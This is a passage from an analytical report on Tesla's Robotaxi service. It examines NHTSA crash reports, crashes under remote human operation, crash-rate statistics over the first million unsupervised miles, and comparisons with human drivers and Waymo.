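- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing
- property damage exceeded a set threshold

Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and report the rest monthly.

These conditions apply regardless of fault, so a crash can be reportable whether another driver hits a Robotaxi at a red light or the Robotaxi drives into a fence. The company must file even if it hasn't verified the information or doesn't agree with it, so first reports can be incomplete. It must send an update if it learns more, but it doesn't have to look for more information.

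The reporting rules are looser for Level 2 cars. A company doesn't have to report a Level 2 crash that only damaged property or left a car needing a tow. Tesla's Bay Area service is Level 2, so if one of its cars dents another vehicle and nobody is hurt, Tesla may not have to report it. Tesla would have to report the same crash in Austin if the damage were above the threshold.

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla opened the Robotaxi service. Every Robotaxi crash therefore falls under the same rules, so counts from different months can be compared.

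NHTSA publishes the reports in a file that it updates monthly. Each entry lists the model of the car, what it collided with, a short narrative by the company, and the month of the crash but not the day. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so the agency doesn't adjust the counts for mileage. It points out that a company with more crashes may simply have driven many more miles. Anyone who wants a crash rate for Tesla's unsupervised cars has to divide the crashes Tesla reported by the miles it announced.

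For most of the service's first year, outsiders couldn't read the narratives either. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three of the public fields, including the narrative. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars that had withheld every narrative in full. It released all 17 in May 2026.

The narratives were more favorable to Tesla than its secrecy had suggested. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. In several, a car, scooter, bus or pedicab ran into a stopped Tesla. The average speed across all 17 crashes was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire. But Samaa TV mentions at least two cases in which a Robotaxi clipped mirrors with a nearby car, and one in which it failed to avoid a dog that had run into the road. Tesla wrote that the dog ran away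 afterwards.

### The reports on file before the July call

Tesla had filed four more crash reports by the time Elluswamy spoke. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described them on 20 July, two days before the call, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, summarizes all four. Two were for collisions in Austin with reversing vehicles, which may well fit Elluswamy's description, but the other two don't fit it.

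One of them happened in Houston in May. According to the copy of Tesla's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and was getting help from a remote employee. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The car had no passenger, and Tesla reported no injuries. In Dallas, a Robotaxi turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain barrier. Walford mentions no remote operator there, so the software was presumably driving.

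Tesla describes its service in both cities as unsupervised from launch, so these crashes should fall within the 380,000 miles. In both crashes, a moving Tesla hit something stationary. Elluswamy was therefore wrong to say that any reports were of others hitting a stationary Tesla, and Tesla's own filings already contradicted this when he said it.

Elluswamy applied his statement to all 380,000 miles, but he may have been thinking only of the latest month, which it describes accurately. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) covers the reports for mid-June to mid-July, which list two crashes. In both, a human driver ran into a stationary Robotaxi with no passengers, and nobody was hurt. One of the Robotaxis was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when an SUV behind it tried to change lanes and hit it.

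He might also have left out the Houston crash because an employee, not the software, was driving, but that would not explain leaving out the Dallas one. His statement misled investors about whether Tesla's cars had ever caused a collision, though neither crash was serious, so investors who took him to mean that nobody had been badly hurt were right.

### Crashes under remote driving

The Houston crash is one of five in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two more from August. In Dallas, an operator moved a Model Y forward after it had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV, and the car touched the SUV. In Austin, an operator steering a Model Y down an alley, between a dumpster and a utility pole, hit the dumpster. Neither car had passengers.

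| Month | City | What the car hit | Speed | Safety monitor on board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph | Yes | Lambert |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | about 9 mph | Yes | Samaa TV |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | No | Platform Aeronaut |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | No | Lambert |
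| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | about 1 mph | No | Lambert |

The Houston crash was the only driverless one on file before the July call. In the two earlier crashes, the cars carried monitors but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

The fence crash seems to have injured someone. Electrek's list of Tesla's first nine crashes includes a July 2025 collision with a fixed object at 8 mph that caused a minor injury. The month, speed and kind of object all match the fence crash. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was probably the safety monitor. A human was driving, but while Tesla withheld the narrative, a reader of the file would have blamed the software for the injury.

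Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, and in July the newsletter Motorhead called this a "100% collision rate". This is true but can't be used to estimate the risk, because a takeover that goes well doesn't produce a crash report. To judge the remote drivers, we would need to know how often they take over. Three driverless crashes would be a decent record for 10,000 takeovers but a terrible one for 30.

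The reports do support a weaker criticism. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 driverless crashes up to the end of September. Remote drivers were in control in three of them, or one in eight. If remote driving is as occasional as Electrek reports, it makes up far less than an eighth of the distance, so crashes per mile must be much more frequent when employees drive than when the software does. This is partly because employees drive the most difficult stretches. Motorhead notes that in four of the five cases, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over.

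According to Samaa TV, Tesla told lawmakers that employees drive remotely only below 10 mph, to move cars that are stuck. All five crashes happened below that speed, so the limit doesn't prevent collisions, though it keeps the damage small.

Motorhead also objects to how Tesla labels these crashes. Tesla reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two of them, it didn't list a remote operator in the driver field, so only the narrative shows that there was one. Tesla was right to file these reports, because it has to report a crash if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. But someone who sorts the file by engagement will count all five against the software.

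Crashes that happened while Tesla employees were driving the cars remotely have to be counted when judging the Robotaxi service, because it relies on these employees to get its cars out of trouble. It would be fair to exclude them when judging only the software. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox have filed since 2021.

### The Austin bollards

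In August a passenger in Austin filmed the summer's best-known Robotaxi collision on a phone. The car failed to get around a curb extension marked with plastic posts. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes it creeping forward, backing up, creeping forward again and then driving through the posts with an audible thud. The car then continued the journey.

This happened after the July call, so it doesn't contradict what Elluswamy said then, but it does count against citing the million miles as a testament to safety two or three weeks later. A driving examiner would fail a learner for it, even though plastic posts do little harm to a car and the passenger was apparently unhurt.

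Electrek (2026) argues that the car had detected the posts, since it stopped for them. It says the software misidentified the space as a right-turn lane and then couldn't correct the error. Electrek blames the lack of the detailed maps that Waymo uses, without which a Tesla has to work out the road layout as it drives. If that is right, the crash counts against Elluswamy's dismissal of high-definition maps, which he rejected along with lidar and radar, but it doesn't show that cameras are insufficient.

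However, the diagnosis rests on a video, and Electrek acknowledges that nobody can tell from it whether a remote operator was involved. An employee might have told the car to proceed or driven it through the posts. The crash reports may not settle the matter either. Nobody was hit or taken to hospital and the car drove away, so Tesla had no duty to report the collision if the damage was below NHTSA's threshold. The reports therefore count the more consequential crashes and can leave out many minor collisions with plastic posts.

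The other crashes don't test cameras any better. In Houston, a human was steering when the car hit a stump hidden in grass. In Dallas, the car may have failed to detect the chain, or may have detected it and misjudged the turn. To show that cameras suffice, Tesla would have to show that its crash rate is low enough, which a handful of crash descriptions can't do.

### Injuries and the first Cybercab crashes

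By Motorhead's count, Tesla reported 19 Robotaxi crashes with a safety monitor on board. Two injured someone, and one of those injuries required hospital treatment. Fortune (2026) found that Tesla only later changed its report of a July 2025 crash to show a hospitalization. The rules are meant to work this way, but a crash listed without injuries in the latest file may later be changed to show one.

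Motorhead lists one driverless crash, in August or September, that put someone in hospital. The crash may have happened before or after Elluswamy announced the million miles. No driverless crash appears to have injured anyone before the July call.

The crash may have involved a Cybercab. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Electrek had found eight Cybercab crashes in NHTSA's data by mid-November. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four happened in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah, while a human was supervising a Cybercab fitted with a steering wheel and pedals. Those four are little help in judging the Robotaxi service, since they did not happen on unsupervised miles.

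Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* puts the speeds in the four driverless crashes at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph). Loynds's descriptions suggest that other drivers caused two of them, one by hitting a Cybercab in a parking lot and the other by rear-ending one in traffic. In the other two, one Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 mph.

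Loynds and Webtekno disagree about which crashes caused injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin with a "minor" injury that involved a hospital. Webtekno says both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver. Motorhead's tally supports Loynds because it includes a hospitalization among the driverless crashes, although the car in that crash could have been a Model Y. Tesla's report on another crash, a 53 mph collision with a passenger car, lists the injuries as "unknown".

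Photos of a Cybercab missing its driver-side door panel also circulated in October. Lambert (2026) could not establish who was at fault (*Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*). Tesla has no permit to run robotaxis in Philadelphia, so a human was presumably supervising that car too.

### Counting the driverless crashes

Motorhead counts 43 Robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The crashes without monitors began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead is highly critical of Tesla, but running counts by others are consistent with its total. Electrek's count was 17 in May, Lambert's was 22 in July and 36 in October, and Loynds, relaying Electrek's November count, gives more than 40.

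The split between crashes with and without monitors is less certain. In July, Motorhead wrote that all 22 crashes then on file had a safety driver in the front passenger seat, including the one in Houston. The November tally has only 19 such crashes, so at least three of the 22 must have moved to the driverless group. The later version is more plausible, at least for the Houston crash, because Tesla had no monitors in its customer rides there and listed that car's driver as remote.

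Based on the November figures, Tesla's unsupervised cars had 18 crashes up to the end of August, and perhaps one or two more in the first three days of September. That was one crash per 50,000 to 55,000 miles at the time of the announcement. By the end of September, they had had 24 crashes in nearly two million miles, or at most 83,000 miles per crash.

Hardly any of this was visible on 3 September. The public file then held about 24 Robotaxi reports, the 22 from July and the two that EVwire described in August. Seventeen of those dated from March or earlier, before the first driverless crash, so at most seven were driverless. An outsider who checked the million miles against the file on the day of the launch would have found at most one driverless crash per 140,000 miles, and would have underestimated the crash rate by a factor of at least two and a half.

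Electrek made the opposite mistake. Its article on the launch countered "zero notable incidents" by citing at least 17 crashes listed in government documents by May. Over 380,000 miles, 17 crashes would be one every 22,000 miles. But those crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, and Fortune had counted 14 by January, when Tesla was just starting to carry customers without monitors. The great majority of the cars in these crashes were supervised, and by Motorhead's count all of them were. The 380,000 miles don't include supervised driving, so crashes of supervised cars don't belong in the calculation.

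The relevant crashes are the driverless ones up to 22 July. Motorhead lists six by the end of June and three in July, some of which may have happened after that date. Six to nine crashes in 380,000 miles is one every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. Electrek was right that crashes had been reported, but its comparison made the crash rate look about two or three times as high as it was.

Fortune divided an estimated 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes to get a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles for the supervised period. This is probably too favourable to Tesla, because the paid total includes the Bay Area, where Tesla doesn't have to report minor crashes, while the 14 crashes are all from Austin. Elluswamy's October 2025 figure for Austin alone was just over 250,000 miles. Electrek's list has eight crashes up to the end of that month, which works out to about one every 31,000 miles.

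Tesla's cars therefore crashed less often per mile without monitors than with them. This doesn't mean that the monitors were useless, since Tesla also kept changing the software, expanded to other cities, and could choose when and where to remove the monitors. Still, if removing them had made the cars much more dangerous, reported crashes should have risen faster than mileage.

### Did the record get worse?

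Motorhead's November article reports a "surge" in August and September and argues that Robotaxi crashes increased faster than miles driven. Crashes rose from three in July to nine in August, but Tesla was also more than doubling its monthly mileage.

The table compares the driverless crashes with the unsupervised miles in each period. Tesla's totals give the mileage at the end of June and the approximate mileage at the end of September. The figures in between are based on the assumption that the total grew by a steady 17% a week from 22 July to 3 September.

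| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Unsupervised miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 6 | about 250,000 | 42,000 |
| July | 3 | about 215,000 | 72,000 |
| August | 9 | about 470,000 | 52,000 |
| September | 6 | about 1,050,000 | 175,000 |

August was somewhat worse than July, though with so few crashes the difference could easily be chance. September was much better than either. The comparison also holds without the monthly estimates. In the third quarter, Tesla had 18 driverless crashes in about 1.7 million miles, or one every 97,000 miles. The number of crashes surged, as Motorhead says, but the crash rate was less than half that of the first six months.

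This result doesn't depend on Motorhead's revised classification. If all 22 crashes on file in July did involve safety monitors, the number of driverless crashes in the first half of the year would fall from six to three. That would be one crash every 83,000 miles, slightly worse than in the third quarter.

Late reports are a better reason for doubt, because the most recent month is the most likely to be incomplete. Companies report less severe crashes monthly, and NHTSA then needs time to publish them. The totals may show such a delay. They rose by seven, from Lambert's count of 36 to Motorhead's 43, but only six driverless crashes date from September. Unless the seventh was a supervised crash or the two counted differently, at least one earlier crash was added late.

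A few late crash reports would not erase September's improvement. To match August's crash rate, Tesla would have needed about 20 driverless crashes in September, 14 more than Motorhead found. To match the rate for the first half of the year, it would have needed 25. Ordinary delays are unlikely to account for that many missing reports, but NHTSA is already investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report other crashes on time. If it finds that Tesla also held back Robotaxi reports, the September figure would be the first to need correcting.

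## Work out how much one million miles can show

Electrek pointed out in September that 380,000 miles is less than the average American drives in a lifetime. A million miles is therefore fewer than three lifetimes of driving. Most people never kill anyone with a car, so a fleet can drive that far without a death and still be far more dangerous than human drivers. Injuries and minor crashes happen much more often, so a million miles can show more about them.

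### The rule of three

Statisticians usually treat crashes as rare and independent, meaning that one crash doesn't change the chance of another. In the simplest version, every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, r. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), the formula from the Poisson model, where e is about 2.718 and rn is the expected number of crashes. A fleet expected to have one crash has a 37% chance of having none, and a fleet expected to have three has a 5% chance of having none.

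If a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, we can calculate the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record. By convention, we reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. At a crash rate of r per mile, the probability of a clean record is e^(−rn). Setting this to 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, or roughly 3, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

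The limit is 7.9 events per million miles after 380,000 miles, and 3 per million after one million miles. The rule applies only to events that did not happen. Tesla could use it for deaths, but not for the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, because it had already reported several driverless ones by July.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would turn up at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. To work out the probability that the fleet is safe, we also need to know how likely that was before it drove a mile.

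### Deaths

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts the US traffic death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

At the 2025 rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.011 deaths in a million miles, so they would drive that far without a death about 99% of the time. A fleet ten times as deadly would do so 90% of the time. By the rule of three, a million miles without a death rules out only fleets more than about 270 times as deadly as human drivers. To show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers, Tesla would need about 270 million miles without a death, or 300 million at the 2026 rate. At the pace of early December 2026, about 230,400 miles a day, that would take more than three years.

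Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this reasoning well known in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had by then driven about 1.3 million miles, similar to the distance Tesla claims, with 11 crashes. An earlier study had found this too little to compare them with human drivers on injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

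| Miles needed to | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

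The first row applies the rule of three to the human rates of 2013. The other rows allow for events, and the distances become much longer because random variation in a count is about as large as its square root. To estimate a rate to within 20% at the 95% confidence level, a fleet needs about 96 events, since (1.96 / 0.2)² is about 96. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. If a 50% chance were acceptable, 5 billion miles would be enough for deaths instead of 11 billion.

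*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter target of 0.71 per 100 million miles and doubles the result as a safety margin, which brings the requirement to 844 million clean miles.

In a statement printed by Automotive Fleet, Paddock concluded more broadly that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability". That is right for deaths but too broad for less severe outcomes, since the study's own table shows that a fleet with no injuries would need less than half that distance to support a conclusion about injuries. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars driving around the clock would cover the distance needed for deaths in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. But that test would expose the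 public to the cars before anyone knew how safe they were.

### Injury crashes

We assume that human drivers on comparable city streets have three or four injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's own estimate is close to that. According to DoNews, Tesla's October safety report says human drivers would have had nine injury crashes in the 3.1 million miles the fleet had covered, or 2.9 per million.

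A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have a 5% chance of completing a million miles without an injury crash at the lower rate, and a 2% chance at the higher one. A million miles without an injury crash would therefore be fairly good evidence that the fleet was safer. The July figure was much weaker evidence. Even if "zero notable incidents" meant no injuries, a fleet with the human rate would have a 22% to 32% chance of completing 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

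The first million miles may have included an injury crash. Motorhead lists a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital, although Tesla's report, as relayed by DoNews, has no injuries up to 18 October. If that crash happened before the announcement, the million miles are only a weak hint that the fleet's injury-crash rate is lower than the human rate, instead of fairly good evidence. A fleet with the human rate would have a 9% to 20% chance of at most one injury crash over that distance. The crash matters far less to the record up to 18 October, because a fleet with the human rate should expect nine injury crashes by then and would have at most one only about once in 800 times.

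The result depends just as much on the human rate. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. At that rate, human drivers would cover a million miles without a reported injury 46% of the time, so even an injury-free million would show almost nothing. But their figure counts injured people instead of crashes and covers all American roads, including highways, so it is a poor match for a city taxi.

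One injury crash would not show that the fleet is unsafe either. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. Even a fleet that safe would have at least one injury crash in about a third of million-mile stretches.

A few million miles can show that a system is safer than human drivers if the difference is large. In June 2026 Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. The RAND table gives a much higher figure, 161 million miles, because it assumes an improvement of only 20%. But for crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the human benchmark over the same Atlanta miles was only about 1.2 crashes. At that rate, human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none,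 so even a perfect record could not have shown that Waymo was better.

### All reported crashes

Tesla's unsupervised cars had about 18 reportable crashes in their first million miles. That is enough to estimate the crash rate directly, but the count could have been higher or lower by chance. The usual 95% interval is 10.7 to 28.4 crashes per million miles, or one crash every 35,000 to 94,000 miles. At the lowest rate in that interval, there would be only a 2.5% chance of 18 or more crashes in a million miles, and at the highest, only a 2.5% chance of 18 or fewer.

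A million miles is thus enough to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of about 2.7. Estimating it to within 20% would take 96 crashes, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Tesla would need 5.3 million miles to record that many at 18 crashes per million miles, or about 17 million miles at September's lower rate. Kalra and Paddock also noted that measuring a fleet's crash rate takes longer as the fleet gets safer.

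The interval accounts only for chance, not for crashes that Tesla reports late or errors in separating supervised cars from driverless ones. Judging whether 18 is a good number also requires knowing how often human drivers have equally minor collisions.

Waymo's first million driverless miles had similar limits. Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects and no injuries. Nine of the contacts caused no damage, and only two were comparable to the crashes in a federal sample of police-recorded crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2 per million miles, a thirtyfold range.

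But Waymo (2023) published that paper when it announced its million miles, and said it wanted to encourage more transparency in the industry, while Elluswamy announced only the number of miles.

### Shortcuts

Peter Bishop of the firm Adelard suggested avoiding the enormous distances in the RAND study by counting crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a system safety mailing list, he argued that seat belts and air bags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human.

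The RAND table gives a requirement of 1.6 million miles for reported crashes. The requirement falls to about 800,000 miles with the study's higher estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, which includes unreported crashes. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a calculation of 725,000 miles at the stricter confidence level of 99%. Tesla had driven far enough to meet the two lower requirements, but all three assume no crashes, and Tesla had 18.

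Other proposals go further and use near misses. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, tests limited to dangerous situations, and measures of how close cars came to colliding. Near misses are common enough to count within a million miles, though Tesla would have to publish data on them.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) raises the good objection that the link between near misses and accidents probably doesn't hold in the rare, difficult cases. The same problem affects minor crashes. A car that touches a parked SUV at 0.4 mph has misjudged a gap, which is little evidence of whether it would see a pedestrian in low sun at 40 mph. If the worst crashes have different causes from the small ones, nobody can estimate Tesla's death rate by scaling down from 18 minor collisions.

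Zhao and colleagues include what engineers know before the road test in the calculation. Suppose the goal is a car a hundred times less deadly than human drivers. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the design has achieved it, 69 million miles without a death are enough to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. The initial confidence must be based on evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately from the main software. Outsiders who have no such evidence about Tesla's cars have no good reason to start at 90%, and even 69 million miles is 69 times the distance Tesla claims.

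### Software updates during the count

All these calculations assume a constant crash rate. Zhao and colleagues accept this assumption for an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions, but developers keep updating automated cars while they collect the miles. The crash rate calculated from the pooled miles is therefore an average across all the versions, most of which are no longer in use.

One million miles could fail to reveal a bad update that had just gone out to every car. Suppose Tesla had installed a new version a week before the launch. At that week's pace, the cars would have driven about 149,000 of the million miles on it. If the new version had no crashes at all, we could use the rule of three to exclude only rates above 20 per million miles, which is worse than the fleet's average. If it crashed twice as often as the old one, the expected total would rise from 18 crashes to about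 21, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Tesla can also use this argument to discount old crashes. If engineers have fixed the fault behind a crash in May, that crash is weaker evidence about the cars of September. But the crash-free miles from May are then weaker evidence too, so Tesla can't count those miles and leave out the crash.

The crash reports allow a rough test of whether the crash rate was constant. It could have been through the end of August. A steady 19 crashes per million miles would produce about 5 in the first half of the year, 4 in July and 9 in August, and Motorhead's counts were 6, 3 and 9. But September had more than half of all the miles driven by the end of that month and only 6 of the 24 crashes, which would happen about 0.5% of the time at a constant rate. Three late reports for September would raise that to 3%, so the drop is probably real, but better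 software, different streets or the arrival of the Cybercab could explain it.

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* recommends an engineering model for changing failure rates called Crow-AMSAA, in which the total number of failures grows as a power of the distance. An exponent of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower exponent means improvement. In the third quarter, Tesla's total of driverless crashes rose fourfold while its mileage rose about eightfold, which gives an exponent of about 0.67. In this model the current rate is the average multiplied by the exponent, so at the end of September it would be about 8 crashes per million miles, compared with an average of 12. A curve through two points is only an illustration, but it shows how far a pooled average can lag behind the current rate when a fleet is improving or getting worse.

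### New cities, new cars and a short summer

Pooling the miles also averages over places. If a tenth of the million miles came from Florida, a clean record there would rule out only rates above 30 per million miles. Waymo analyzed Atlanta separately because the city has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. The Cybercab had not yet carried a customer when Elluswamy spoke, so the million miles are relevant to it only to the extent that it drives like a Model Y.

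Crashes aren't fully independent either. Every car runs much the same software, so a fault that appears in fog can affect many cars on one foggy morning. These clusters make the true uncertainty wider than the Poisson interval. A long stretch without crashes is also less reassuring, because the cars may not have driven in fog yet.

This matters because Tesla drove 62% of the million miles in the last six weeks, between late July and early September. These miles probably reflect newer software, which is an advantage, but they include no winter weather and few early sunsets. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* adds that a company can accumulate easy miles on empty roads. Customers' bookings limit this, but Tesla still chose the districts and the hours.

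### The moment of the announcement

Elluswamy gave his totals on an earnings call and at a product launch, when Tesla wanted good news. The rule of three still holds despite that timing, as long as the count starts at the fleet's first mile. The limit would be wrong only if the fleet drove without an event past the mileage at which three would be expected. The chance of that is at most 5%, whichever day Tesla picks for its announcement.

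Choosing the starting point as well would be much more misleading. A fleet that averages three injury crashes per million miles has a 32% chance of driving its first 380,000 miles without one, but an 81% chance of having a stretch at least that long without an injury crash somewhere in its first million miles. Tesla didn't do this, since both of its totals go back to the start of unsupervised driving.

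Tesla could decide which incidents were "notable" after it knew what had happened, and no formula can correct for that. Elluswamy could also have withheld the mileage if the record had been bad. Tesla could remove both doubts by naming in advance the kinds of crash it will count and the dates of its next reports.

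## Compare the record with human drivers

Tesla's unsupervised cars had about 18 reportable crashes in their first million miles. There is no matching count for human drivers because they don't file federal reports of minor collisions. Researchers therefore compare automated fleets with police records of human crashes. Depending on which records they use and how they adjust them, Tesla's crash rate can look nearly ten times as high as the human rate or about the same.

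### What has to match

About half of all crashes by human drivers and a third of their injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. A company that hid its automated cars' crashes would be taking a much bigger risk than these drivers do.

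The mismatch is smaller for serious crashes. Waymo's public safety data page focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, because both the police and the operators of automated cars record these fairly reliably. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, go unreported. It has no such estimate for airbag crashes, so it leaves that rate uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

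The human crash rate also has to come from similar roads. On the kinds of city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo weights each city's human rate toward the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

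Comparisons can also mistakenly count crashes on one side and crashed vehicles on the other. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. An automated fleet's rate is like the individual driver's, because it excludes the miles driven by the cars the fleet collides with. By Waymo's figures, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

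The comparison doesn't require deciding who was at fault, as long as both records include every crash. The police data on human drivers also include crashes that someone else caused, such as being rear-ended at a red light. Anyone who removes such crashes from Tesla's record has to remove them from the human record as well.

### The claim of 3.6 to 9 times

According to a widely repeated comparison, the Robotaxis that still had safety monitors crashed 3.6 to 9 times as often as human drivers. DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026) quotes it from a site called EV Expert. The figures match those in Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, which lists nine crashes in Austin from July to November 2025. Electrek took the distance, about 500,000 miles, from a chart in Tesla's quarterly report, which works out to one crash every 55,000 miles. Human drivers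 have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one crash every 200,000 miles when an estimate of unreported crashes is included. The first rate gives the factor of 9 and the second gives 3.6.

The factor of 9 is too high, given that mileage. It compares every crash Tesla had to report with only the human crashes reported to police. The human figure of one crash every 500,000 miles also counts each crash once, even if it involves several vehicles. Counted per vehicle, Americans are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, which reduces the factor to 5.5. If half of all crashes go unreported, humans crash about once every 150,000 miles, and the factor falls to 2.7.

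The 3.6 figure already allows for unreported human crashes. DSHR's Blog calls it "probably low" because it guesses that three of the nine crashes were too minor for a human driver to report, but excluding those three would lower the nine to six and leave the 3.6 unchanged.

But Electrek's mileage includes the Bay Area, which makes Tesla's crash rate look lower. If Austin's total grew from 250,000 miles in October to 300,000 by the end of November, the cars there crashed once every 33,000 miles, about 4.5 times the human rate after both corrections to the benchmark. This estimate falls within the published range mostly because the range's errors partly cancel out.

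Fortune's calculation for the first 14 crashes has the same flaw. It put the Robotaxi crash rate at four times the human rate using Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and at eight times using the rate of police-reported crashes.

Electrek is right that the record reflects worse on the software because the monitors were there to prevent crashes and presumably prevented some. But the comparison includes minor collisions, and counting only injury crashes changes the result. At most two of the nine crashes injured anyone, and human drivers on Austin's streets would have about one injury crash in 300,000 miles. These numbers are far too small to show that the supervised Robotaxis had injury crashes more often than human drivers.

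### Waymo's method

Waymo's researchers have developed the most thorough method for such comparisons. The main peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million rider-only miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and calculated the human rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same places, vehicle types and road types. They divided the crashes into 11 types.

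According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly. An earlier study in the same series, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of any severity. Waymo's advantage was therefore smaller when the comparison included minor collisions, which make up most of Tesla's record.

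Waymo now uses this method on its safety page for all its rider-only miles up to June 2026. The rates below are per million miles and exclude freeways.

| Crashes with | Waymo, all cities | Humans, all cities | Waymo, Austin | Humans, Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 2.32 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.52 | 3.25 |

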